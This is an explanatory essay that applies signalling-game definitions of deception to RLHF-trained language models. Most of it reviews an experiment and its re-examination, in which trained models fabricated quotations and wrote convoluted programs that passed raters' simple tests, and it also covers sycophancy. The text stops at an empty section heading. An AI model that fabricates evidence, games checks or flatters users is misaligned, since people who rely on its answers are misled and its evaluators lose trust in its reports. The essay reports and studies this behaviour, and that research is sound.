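# Measuring deception in language models trained on human approval with signalling-game definitions

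## Signalling games, deception without intent, and training on human approval

A signalling game is a mathematical model of communication between a sender, who knows some fact, and a receiver, who has to act without knowing it. Philosophers and biologists use these games to study how signals acquire meaning and come to mislead. The games also support a definition of deception that does not refer to intention. Roughly, a signal is deceptive when it moves the receiver's probabilities away from the truth and the sender benefits as a result. The definition was developed from examples of fireflies and birds, but it is not specific to animals.

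Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are obvious candidates for deception without intent. Developers train many of them partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that people prefer. People sometimes prefer wrong answers, and in one experiment raters accepted more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF than before. It is hard to judge whether this is deception by looking at the model's intentions, because people disagree about whether models have any. The signalling definition instead uses probabilities and payoffs, which an experimenter can at least try to measure.

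### The sender–receiver game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the signalling game in 1969, and another philosopher, Brian Skyrms, later recast it in evolutionary terms. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes a round in four steps. Nature selects a state, with some probability for each. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver, who sees the signal but not the state, chooses an act. The state and the act together determine each player's payoff.

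The receiver's credence in a state is the probability it assigns to that state. Fireflies and bacteria may have no opinions, so for them "credence" means only the probability of the state given the signal.

In Lewis's version, both players get 1 if the act matches the state and 0 if it does not, so they want the same thing. Signals mean nothing at the outset, and any one-to-one pairing of states with signals works equally well, provided the receiver responds to each signal with the act that matches its paired state. If the sender sends the same signal in every state, the receiver learns nothing from it and does best to choose the act that matches the most likely state.

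Players can learn to signal without having a plan or a theory of each other. *Signals* (Skyrms 2008, a draft of the book published in 2010) describes players who learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, with a colour of ball for each signal, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, with a colour for each act. After a success, each player adds a ball of the colour just drawn to the urn it came from. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this simple process arrives at perfect communication with probability one.

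Deception becomes possible when interests diverge. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis (Peter, not David) give a two-state example about an imaginary species. A female is either terrestrial or amphibious, with equal probability, and a male who meets her must choose where to mate. Each cell gives her payoff and then his.

| State | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
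| Terrestrial female | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious female | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

The females have three signals. A terrestrial female sends signal 1 three-quarters of the time and signal 3 otherwise. An amphibious female sends signals 1 and 2 three-eighths of the time each, and signal 3 otherwise.

Suppose a male meets an amphibious female and she sends signal 1. Terrestrial females send that signal twice as often, so his credence that she is terrestrial rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and his credence in the truth falls from 1/2 to 1/3. His expected payoff is now 6.7 on dry land, 6 on the beach and 3.3 in the water, so he chooses dry land. He gets nothing and she gets 4. If he had known her type, he would have chosen the water, where he would have got 10 and she would have got nothing. The signal misled him even though he reasoned correctly and knew exactly how often each type sends each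 signal.

### Skyrms's definition and the missing intention

In Skyrms's 2010 definition of deception, which Fallis and Lewis quote in full, a signal carries information when it changes the probabilities of states. It carries misinformation when it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Misinformation is deception if the sender sends it systematically and it "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver".

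To decide who benefits from a signal, Skyrms compares each player's payoff with what that player would have got if the receiver had known the state for certain. By that standard, the amphibious female's signal 1 is deceptive because she gets 4 instead of 0, while the male receiver gets 0 instead of 10. Fallis and Lewis object to this comparison because she would have earned 12 by sending signal 3, which carries no information, so sending signal 1 may simply be a mistake.

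On the older philosophical definition, you deceive people when you intentionally cause them to have a false belief. Skyrms loosens this definition in two ways. He replaces false belief with a shift in probability, because a signal can be effective without producing outright belief. A large bet at poker, for example, can make an opponent fold by creating enough doubt, even if he isn't convinced that you hold a strong hand. Skyrms also replaces intention with benefit to the sender, so that the definition can cover creatures with no thoughts about anyone's beliefs. A female *Photuris* firefly can imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, lure a male and eat him. Biologists call this deception, and they do not need to assume that she has a view about what he thinks.

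Without intention, a definition of deception needs another way to distinguish deceiving people from misleading them by accident, or every honest mistake would count as deception. The definition uses benefit to the sender instead. If a misleading signal benefits the sender, selection or learning will tend to reinforce it, so its recurrence is not accidental even though nobody planned it.

Fallis and Lewis would drop the receiver's loss from the definition, because it doesn't help explain why the signal persists and because requiring it excludes deception for the receiver's own good, such as a white lie. Skyrms thought the requirement mattered little.

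### The ball under three cups

Fallis and Lewis's more basic complaint is about the phrase "the wrong way". A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find it empty. Your credences go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). Suppose the ball is under the second cup. Your credence in the false proposition that it is under the first cup has gone up, so by Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation, even though you have only learned one place where the ball is not.

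The same problem arises whenever there are three or more states, because ruling out a false one raises the probabilities of all the rest, including any other false ones. Skyrms's rule also gives odd results when evidence accumulates. Suppose the first of three states is true and you begin with equal credences in all three. Evidence that moves you to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) counts as misleading because it raises your credence in the second state, which is false. Moving straight back also counts as misleading, because it raises your credence in the third. If further evidence instead moves you from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), that step counts as misleading too, even though the two steps from equal credences together raise your credence in the true state and lower it in both false ones.

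To fix this, Fallis and Lewis judge the credences as a whole and call a signal misleading if and only if it makes them less accurate. The empty cup is then not misleading, because it makes the credences slightly more accurate.

With this change, the game that Skyrms had used to argue, against Kant, that universal deception is possible no longer counts as deceptive. Each signal in that game rules out a false state. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, had already argued that its receivers end up less well informed than they could have been, which is different from being misled. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, describe a closely related game of Skyrms's as strategic withholding of information. The distinction matters for language models because an answer that omits something and an answer that misleads can both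 disappoint a reader, but only the second necessarily reduces accuracy.

An awkward consequence of the accuracy test is that a signal can pass it by making the receiver's beliefs more accurate, yet still lure him to a predator. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a numerical version of the firefly case. A patch of forest holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/2. When the mimicry is new, a male who sees the flash is certain of a mate, so his credence in a predator drops to zero. Over generations the males adapt, and a flash then rules out only the empty patch, leaving a mate at 2/3 and a predator at 1/3. If a predator is in fact waiting, the flash has doubled his credence in the truth from 1/6 to 1/3, but he may still fly to the predator and be killed.

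Fallis and Lewis accept this result. They grant that the predator is being sneaky but deny that her signal is still misleading. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, avoid the result by taking a signal's content from the situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. On their account, the flash still means that a willing mate is present, and it is still false.

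Whether the flash misleads the male depends on how one divides up the possible states, which the theory calls the partition. With only two states, "mate" and "no mate", the same flash lowers the probability of the true state from 2/3 to 1/3, so the adapted male is misled after all.

### Two scores for accuracy

The log score and the Brier score are two common measures of how accurate the receiver's beliefs are. The log score is the logarithm (base 2 here) of the probability the receiver assigns to the true state. It is 0 when the receiver is certain of the truth and falls without limit as that probability approaches 0. The Brier score is the sum, over all states, of the squared difference between the probability the receiver assigns to the state and its truth value, which is 1 if the state is true and 0 if it is false. It ranges from 0 for certainty in the truth to 2 for certainty in a falsehood,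 so lower is better.

Skyrms measures the information in a signal M in favour of a state S as log₂ P(S given M) − log₂ P(S), a formula Martínez also gives in *Deception as Cooperation*. When S is the true state, this is the change in the log score, and a negative value means that the signal was misleading.

Here are both scores for the cases so far, and for one more. The true state comes first in each set of credences.

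| Case | Credences before | Credences after | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibious female, signal 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 | −1 → −1.58 | 0.50 → 0.89 |
| Empty third cup | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | −1.58 → −1 | 0.67 → 0.50 |
| Predator's flash, adapted male | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | −2.58 → −1.58 | 1.06 → 0.89 |
| Misdirected search | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 2/3, 0, 0 | −2 → −1.58 | 0.75 → 0.89 |

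The last row comes from a reader's comment under *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*. A seeker asks a witness whether an object is to the north, east, south or west. The seeker knows that two-thirds of witnesses help and one-third hinder. The object is in the north, and a hindering witness points south. The seeker's credence in the north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the witness might be a hinderer, while credence in the south rises to 2/3. The seeker's log score therefore improves, even though they now walk directly away from the object. The Brier score gets worse, because it penalises putting so much probability on a single false state.

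Formal epistemologists have not agreed on which measure is right, and Fallis and Lewis stay neutral. With exactly two states, the choice hardly matters for a single signal. The Brier score is then 2(1 − p)², where p is the credence in the truth, so the two scores always improve or worsen together. Averages over many people can still move in opposite directions, because one rater who becomes nearly certain of a falsehood can worsen the mean log score much more than the mean Brier score.

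Whether signals reduce accuracy also depends on what one averages over. The male in the mating game loses accuracy when an amphibious female sends signal 1, but his mean log score across all females and signals rises from −1 to about −0.77. In general, a receiver who knows the true frequencies and updates correctly cannot expect to lose accuracy from a signal, so signals can mislead such a receiver only in particular states. People who judge a chatbot's answers may be quite wrong about how often fluent answers are false, and then their average accuracy can fall too.

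### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers, often written by people, and train the model to imitate the answers. The result is a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. This policy usually serves as the reference policy, the fixed starting point for later training.

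The developers then gather many human comparisons. In each one, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one.

People are too slow to judge every answer that training will generate, so the developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the standard way of linking scores to choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the score of answer y, then

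P(raters prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. If one answer scores one point higher, the model predicts that raters will choose it about 73% of the time, and about 88% if it scores two points higher. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

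In the last step the developers adjust the policy to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy, reference policy),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one. Without the penalty the policy could drift towards strange outputs that happen to score well. The number β sets the pressure: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty. The ideal solution has a simple form. Each answer keeps its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by e^(βr), and the results are then rescaled to add up to one. Practical training algorithms only approximate this.

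Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 70% of the time and a persuasive wrong answer 30% of the time, and the reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher. With β = 1, the wrong answer's share rises to about 54%, and with β = 2, to about 76%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, this kind of training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the reference policy's own answers. If the reference policy almost never shows the behaviour, there is almost nothing to amplify. They study sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, and trace it to preference data in which raters favour agreement.

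RLHF has a close mathematical link with the evolutionary side of signalling theory. Skyrms models selection with the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share changes at a rate equal to that share times the gap between the strategy's payoff and the average payoff. In the ideal RLHF solution, as β increases, an answer's probability changes at a rate equal to that probability times the gap between the answer's reward and the average reward. This is the same equation, with reward in place of fitness and β in place of time. Skyrms could do without intention because strategies with above-average payoffs become more frequent, and almost exactly the same mechanism is present in RLHF. One difference is that the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, whereas the receivers in a signalling game may adapt.

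### Correctness, approval and reward

Correctness, human approval and reward are distinct properties of an answer in this process, but they are easy to confuse. An answer is correct or incorrect regardless of what anyone thinks of it. As a proxy for correctness, researchers use a gold label, a verdict they treat as true, such as one from experts without a time limit or from a full set of tests. An answer has human approval when a rater judges it right or prefers it to the alternative. Its reward is the score that the reward model assigns.

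Approval diverges from correctness whenever a rater is hurried, lacks expertise or is charmed. It also diverges because a comparison records which answer the rater preferred, and both may be wrong. Reward diverges from approval because the reward model is trained on a limited sample of choices and has to extrapolate to answers unlike any in it. It can give a high score to an answer that every rater would reject.

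RLHF rewards correctness only to the extent that raters recognise it and the reward model learns the pattern. The penalty restrains a move towards true answers just as much as a move towards false ones. Shapira and colleagues contrast this with training in which the reward comes from a proof checker or from tests run on a program. In that kind of training, a reward that favours wrong answers means that someone specified the check badly, whereas in RLHF it can accurately reflect what the raters liked.

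To ask whether a model trained in this way sends deceptive signals, we first have to decide which parts of the training process correspond to the game's state, sender, receiver and payoffs, and this is not obvious. The answer looks like the signal, and the person reading it looks like the receiver. But Lewis's sender observes the state, while a language model may have no information about whether its answer is right. The payoffs differ too. In Lewis's game they depend on the act the receiver chooses, whereas in RLHF the score comes from a reward model, which may never have been trained on this rater's judgments or this question.

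## An experiment in which raters accepted more wrong answers after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models with RLHF and paid people to judge answers from before and after training. The trained models were right about as often as before, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Three researchers trying to build on it then found what they regard as major bugs in its training code, and the two groups disagree about what the experiment shows.

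Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". Earlier studies had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive or training it on malicious examples. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would become misleading under "standard, innocuous practices". Much of the later dispute is about whether the practices they used were standard.

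### Two tasks with known answers

The experiment needed questions with a definite right answer that is hard to check in a few minutes. For the first task, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each question had four options, and the researchers kept the right one and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes. The gold label came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. The model had to choose an option and write an argument for it.

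The second task used APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems, which the model had to solve in Python. The gold label came from unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and checks the output. Problems have 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, including obscure ones.

The reading model was Llama-2-7B and the programming model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, each with about seven billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned them to imitate good answers, using 531 examples for reading and 2,148 for programming. The fine-tuned models were the reference policies, which the researchers then trained further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

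### Three training rewards

Wen and colleagues ran RLHF twice on the reading task, each time with a different reward model. They trained the task-specific reward model on human judgments of 8,525 answers to questions of this kind, each with its supporting argument. The judgments came from an earlier study of debate, whose judges were told to do their best and had no time limit. They trained the general reward model on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' answers. The run with the general reward model is closer to ordinary practice, because Chatbot Arena data is a widely accepted source of human preferences.

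The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they simulated one. In a pilot study, their raters had checked programs mainly by writing simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. A test counted as simple if many of the reference policy's programs passed it.

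This reward resembled human judgment quite closely. Its correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters and 0.49 between the raters' verdicts and the full set of tests. Still, the programming run is RLHF only in a loose sense, because its reward was a rule the researchers wrote to mimic raters.

### The raters and the sample

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programming task, they hired 20 people with Python experience, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering. Everyone judged ten practice answers, and the researchers dropped those who were very inaccurate or careless, agreed blindly with the model or appeared to be pasting in ChatGPT's answers. That left 35 raters for reading and 10 for programming.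 Dropping the people who agreed blindly should, if anything, have made the remaining group less likely to accept wrong answers.

Raters on the reading task had three minutes per answer and could see the whole passage. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so they could search it but not read all of it. Programming raters had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. Raters didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF, and none saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that an answer was correct on a five-point scale. The researchers counted an answer as accepted only if the confidence was above 50%, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

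The researchers drew 250 questions from each dataset in two batches. The first batch had 100 questions that the reference policy and the trained model both answered correctly and 100 that both answered incorrectly. The second had 50 questions that only one of them answered correctly. The researchers reweighted the verdicts to correct for this uneven sampling when calculating the approval rate, the evaluation error rate and correctness.

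The false-acceptance rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, roughly 100 per comparison. This keeps the comparison fair, because one model's errors might otherwise fall on easier questions than the other's. But the published rate therefore excludes wrong answers to questions that the other model got right.

### Approval rose and correctness did not

| Task and reward | Approval rate | Evaluation error rate | False-acceptance rate |
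|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after RLHF in all three runs, but correctness barely changed, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. The abstract reports increases of 24.1% on reading and 18.3% on programming. These are percentage-point differences between the false-acceptance rates in the first and last rows. The 58.5% in the first row is higher than the 50% expected from a rater who tossed a coin.

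The reading model was hardly better than chance at any stage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that, in the run with the general reward model, about 52% of its answers were correct before RLHF and about 50% after. Guessing between the two options gives 50%. In programming, about 35% of the reference policy's programs were correct.

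One can work out from these figures where the extra approval came from. The approval rate counts right answers that raters accepted plus wrong answers that they accepted. The evaluation error rate counts wrong answers that they accepted plus right answers that they rejected. The sum of the two therefore includes every wrongly accepted answer twice and every right answer once, so

share of all answers that are wrong and accepted = (approval rate + evaluation error rate − correctness) / 2.

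With the general reward model, this share rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, nearly all of the 9.4-point gain in approval. If correctness stayed flat in the programming run, wrong acceptances there rose by about 14 points, again nearly all of the 14.3-point gain in approval. With the task-specific reward model and flat correctness, wrong acceptances rose by nearly 11 points but approval rose by only 6, so raters must also have accepted fewer of the right answers.

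The same arithmetic suggests that the published false-acceptance rates somewhat overstate the effect across all wrong answers. In the run with the general reward model, about half of all answers were wrong. Wrong answers that raters accepted rose by 9.3 points as a share of all answers, which corresponds to a rise of 15 to 19 points as a share of wrong answers. On the questions that both models got wrong, the rise was 23.5 points. Sampling noise may explain the difference, since only 50 questions represented all those on which the models differed.

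The increase in errors was spread across most raters rather than coming from a few gullible ones. Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models and found that it rose after RLHF for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and comes from ten raters.

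The raters put no less effort into judging the trained model. On the reading task they used their full three minutes for both models. On the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The researchers also trained models on true correctness instead. These models became more accurate and misled people much less, which suggests that the training code could teach the tasks.

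### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Wen and colleagues also read the answers and the raters' comments to see what had changed. On the reading task, both the reference policy and the trained model invented evidence. The trained model's inventions were more convincing than the reference policy's, which were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, so raters could dismiss them.

One question was about what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals. Both models chose the wrong option, that publishers' funds would increase. The reference policy gave a loose argument that publishers would save money and attract more submissions. The trained model produced what looked like passages from the article, which named researchers and estimated benefits of billions of dollars to the British and American economies. Wen and colleagues classify this as fabricated evidence. The rater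 agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

The trained model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up. Its arguments were also more consistent. The reference policy might begin by defending option A and end by defending option B, which revealed the error. After RLHF, the arguments usually defended the same option throughout, and their faulty causal reasoning was harder to spot.

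On the programming task, raters usually wrote three to five tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them, while the reference policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. The raters' tests were new to the model, but they were simple, and the model had been trained to pass simple tests.

In one problem, a program receives a list of 1s and −1s and must decide, for various stretches of the list, whether the numbers could be rearranged so that the stretch adds up to zero. Both models wrote incorrect programs. The reference policy's passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the trained model's passed 26.8%. The reference policy's mistake was in a short, clearly named helper function, where a reader could find it. The trained model's program was a tangle of loops and conditions, so the rater gave up on reading it and relied on tests, all of which passed.

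Measurements of the code support this reading. After RLHF, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the separate paths through a program. They also had fewer of the mistakes that raters usually checked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

### What the training code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to extend the reading experiment to feedback from AI, and began by rerunning it with the general reward model and the original code. Much as Wen and colleagues had described, the reward rose during training and correctness fell slightly. But in any given run, about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, either A or B. Wen and colleagues had not known that even the reference policy they released chose B 88.5% of the time.

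Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the code cut each story to its first few hundred tokens before passing it to the model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o both versions of each story and asked whether the short one still contained enough information to answer the question. In 86 to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that it did not. Unless the wording of the options gave clues, a model that answered perfectly whenever it had enough information and guessed otherwise would have been right only about 56% of the time. It was therefore almost inevitable that correctness would not improve on this task.

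The reward models had even less information. According to Chandna and colleagues, both scored answers during RLHF using only the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, without any of the story. The task-specific reward model was also trained on examples without the story. Neither could distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. Since the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, almost the only way to earn more reward was to write arguments that sounded better.

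The code for the programming experiment also removed part of roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and it cut off the model's own programs at 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have favoured dense code, which is harder to read. The limit could instead explain the tangled programs that Wen and colleagues attributed to the reward. It is a smaller fault than the missing stories, though, and Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if it explained most of the effect on programming.

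### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading experiment and reran it with the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, a model that could take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, whereas the original had answered first and then argued for its answer. Finally, they rewrote the reward model's instructions to identify which quotations matched the story word for word, so it could distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

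In the repaired experiment, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. Reward hacking, a rise in reward without the improvement the reward was supposed to encourage, had disappeared.

The reward hacking could have disappeared because of the full stories, the newer model or the new instructions. To separate these explanations, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy dropped to little better than chance, which shows how much the stories matter for learning the task, but there was still no reward hacking.

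This second result fits poorly with their summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. If that were right, the reward hacking should have returned when they removed the text again. The change of model or of instructions was evidently enough to prevent it, but they did not test the two separately. They reply that either explanation would show the original finding to be fragile, because it would depend on one older model or on one way of wording the task. That is a fair criticism, but a weaker one than the summary makes.

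Chandna and colleagues' test for reward hacking also misses part of what Wen and colleagues measured. It detects reward hacking when reward rises and accuracy falls, so it would miss a model whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments become more persuasive, even though that model would mislead more people. In the original run, accuracy fell by only about two points, and the important change was in what the raters believed. Chandna and colleagues' repaired model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and because they had no raters, nobody knows whether people would find those answers more convincing than the reference policy's mistakes.

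The researchers who reran the experiment repeated only one of the three training runs. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward model or on programming, partly because each run of the repaired experiment occupied eight expensive processors for about three days. They describe their evidence as partial and accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment reveals much about how strongly the incentive operates in ordinary RLHF.

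### The reply from Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues answered in a section of the forum version of the re-examination, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because they wanted to study what happens when supervision is poor. A reward model without access to the story stands in for a person who has no time to check it. Earlier studies of debate had likewise used judges who could not read the whole text. They also point out that popular training software shortens inputs in the same way, and say that the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts but many others cannot.

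They also deny that they engineered the deception. They never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception as such. Many ordinary rewards can be hacked, and using one is not the same as asking for bad behaviour. They add that their raters differed from the reward models in important ways, so they had not designed the persuasion to carry over to people. They concede that intention is a matter of degree and that where to draw the line is debatable.

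Their best point is about the raters. Unlike the reward models, which were never given the story, the raters had all of it on screen and were still misled more often after RLHF. This is an observation of real people, and the re-examination does not undermine it.

The defence of withholding the story from the reward model is less convincing. A hurried person can still look up a quotation, as the raters in this experiment could, but a reward model cannot do so without the text. The judges whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had also not been short of time. Chandna and colleagues note that judges who lacked the story in the earlier debate work had other help, including a tool that checked quotations against the text.

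A different objection comes from a commenter on the forum post, who accepts that faulty RLHF can produce a misleading model but thinks readers had understood the paper to be making a much broader claim. Wen and colleagues now describe their work as a "model organism", meaning a system that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. The paper had contrasted its natural set-up with earlier work that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked", and it did not mention that the stories were shortened or that the reward model did not have them.

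*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small changes in reward can produce large changes in behaviour, repeats the 9.4-point gain in approval and the 1.8-point fall in correctness and calls the case a "powerful, real-world demonstration". Papers continued to cite the experiment after the re-examination. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (November 2026) cites Wen and colleagues for the more cautious claim that optimising for approval can make models more convincing without making them more correct. The experiment supports this claim, because a single case is enough to show that this can happen.

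The programming result has held up best in the dispute. The model received most of the problem descriptions in full, the full set of tests gave a clear gold label, and the reward matched raters' verdicts almost as closely as the raters' verdicts matched one another. Its weaknesses are that it used only ten raters, a simulated reward and a limit on program length. The reading results still show that people accepted more of one trained model's errors, but those results are poor evidence of how RLHF affects a model that has the information it needs to answer correctly.

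### Later work

No published study up to late 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison with new human raters, either with the original models or with repaired ones. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the nearest work, instead measures four kinds of misleading language in a model's answers to three benchmarks before and after RLHF. The four kinds are empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering, which is misleading someone with literally true statements. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%, and all four kinds became more common on a benchmark called Marketplace. This fits the pattern of rising approval without rising honesty. But the study counted types of language, and an answer full of empty rhetoric may still leave the reader with a true belief.

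*RLHS* (2026) proposes replacing RLHF with a method that uses simulated hindsight, so that feedback can reflect how an answer works out. The replacement did substantially better than RLHF in human evaluations, and RLHF on a single task also caused problems that showed up on general tests of truthfulness. These findings make it more plausible that approval and accuracy diverge under RLHF in general, but they do not show how many more wrong answers people accept because of the training, which Wen and colleagues wanted to measure.

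## Who sends, who receives, and what each gains

Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers, but the signalling definition also requires that the sender benefit from the error. When a predatory firefly imitates a mating flash, the male it deceives also provides the benefit, because the predator eats him. RLHF has several possible senders and receivers, and the one that forms the false belief may not be the one that provides the sender's benefit.

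### The policy as sender

The sender could be the trained policy that produced an answer or the training process that shaped the policy. It cannot be the answer itself, which is the signal. Fallis and Lewis point out that a signal has no meaning outside the full strategy it belongs to, so a single answer cannot mislead on its own. If both types of female always sent signal 1, the male would learn nothing from it and would not be misled. Similarly, an invented quotation persuades readers because they are used to quotations that come from the text.

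The trained policy has a strategy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to each question. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Fallis and Lewis note that a mixed strategy can describe one sender who randomises or a population of senders who each always do the same thing. Both descriptions fit a language model, since one can treat the policy as a single sender or its answers as a population whose shares change during training. The mathematics of evolution applies to the second description.

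The sender is the model, not the training process. Training shapes the model's answers much as natural selection shapes the flashes of fireflies. Developers may also gain from persuasive answers, but treating them as the sender would turn a question about the model into one about a company's motives.

### Annotators, reward models and users

The receiver could be the annotator who judges answers for the training data, the reward model that scores answers during training, or the user who reads the trained model's answers. Only the reward model's response changes the policy directly, though it is debatable whether its score counts as a credence.

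Annotators usually judge on someone else's behalf. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles they might have: extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, providing independent evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. The role determines what counts as a mistake. An annotator who stands in for the designers makes a mistake by giving a different answer from the one the designers would have given, even if the designers are wrong. An annotator who provides evidence makes a mistake by getting the fact wrong. If annotators have the authority to settle how a system should behave, there may be no independent fact for them to get wrong.

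The signalling definition requires a true state, so it best fits annotators who provide evidence about facts. Wen and colleagues' raters did this, since they earned more when their verdicts matched the gold label. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, whose choices trained the general reward model, only had to say which answer was better. A visitor who chose a wrong answer may have believed it or just liked its tone.

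Those visitors had written the prompts themselves, so they were also users. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward models more sycophantic, because people who put a misconception into a prompt probably hold it and will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. Having different people write the prompts and judge the answers would remove that link, but the conjecture is untested.

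### Misled raters who supplied no reward

Suppose a policy earned one point whenever a rater accepted its answer, and the rater was paid what Wen and colleagues offered on the reading task. The game would then have the payoffs below, with the policy's listed first in each cell.

| State | Rater accepts | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 1, $3.00 | 0, $1.50 |
| Answer is wrong | 1, $1.50 | 0, $3.00 |

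The policy does better when the rater accepts its answer, whether or not the answer is right. The rater does better by accepting only right answers. Their interests therefore align when the answer is right but conflict when it is wrong, so the policy can gain by misleading the rater.

The payoffs in this table are real for the raters but not for the policy, because the verdicts of the 35 readers and 10 programmers were not used to train it. Its rewards came from other people's judgments or from two unit tests. Wen and colleagues note that the model has access only to its training reward, so it can exploit human raters only if what it learns from that reward carries over to them.

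If the receivers are the raters in the study, the policy gained nothing from misleading them, which is awkward for the definition. One could reply that the relevant receiver is a type of judge, not a particular person. For example, a harmless insect might evolve a wasp's stripes because the local birds avoid wasps. If a new species of bird then arrives and avoids the insect too, it played no part in the evolution of the stripes. But it would be odd to say that the stripes deceive only the old birds, since they fool both species for the same reason.

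The reply works only if the reward and the raters' judgments depend on the same features. They largely did in the programming run, since both relied on simple tests. The reply is weaker for the reading runs, because only the raters could check the story.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by having the same party judge the message and reward the sender. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), one language model sends a message and another reads it and chooses an action. The sender's reward depends directly on how far it persuades the receiver, and only the sender is trained. Using human receivers would be slow because someone would have to judge every training answer.

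### A functional definition for AI systems

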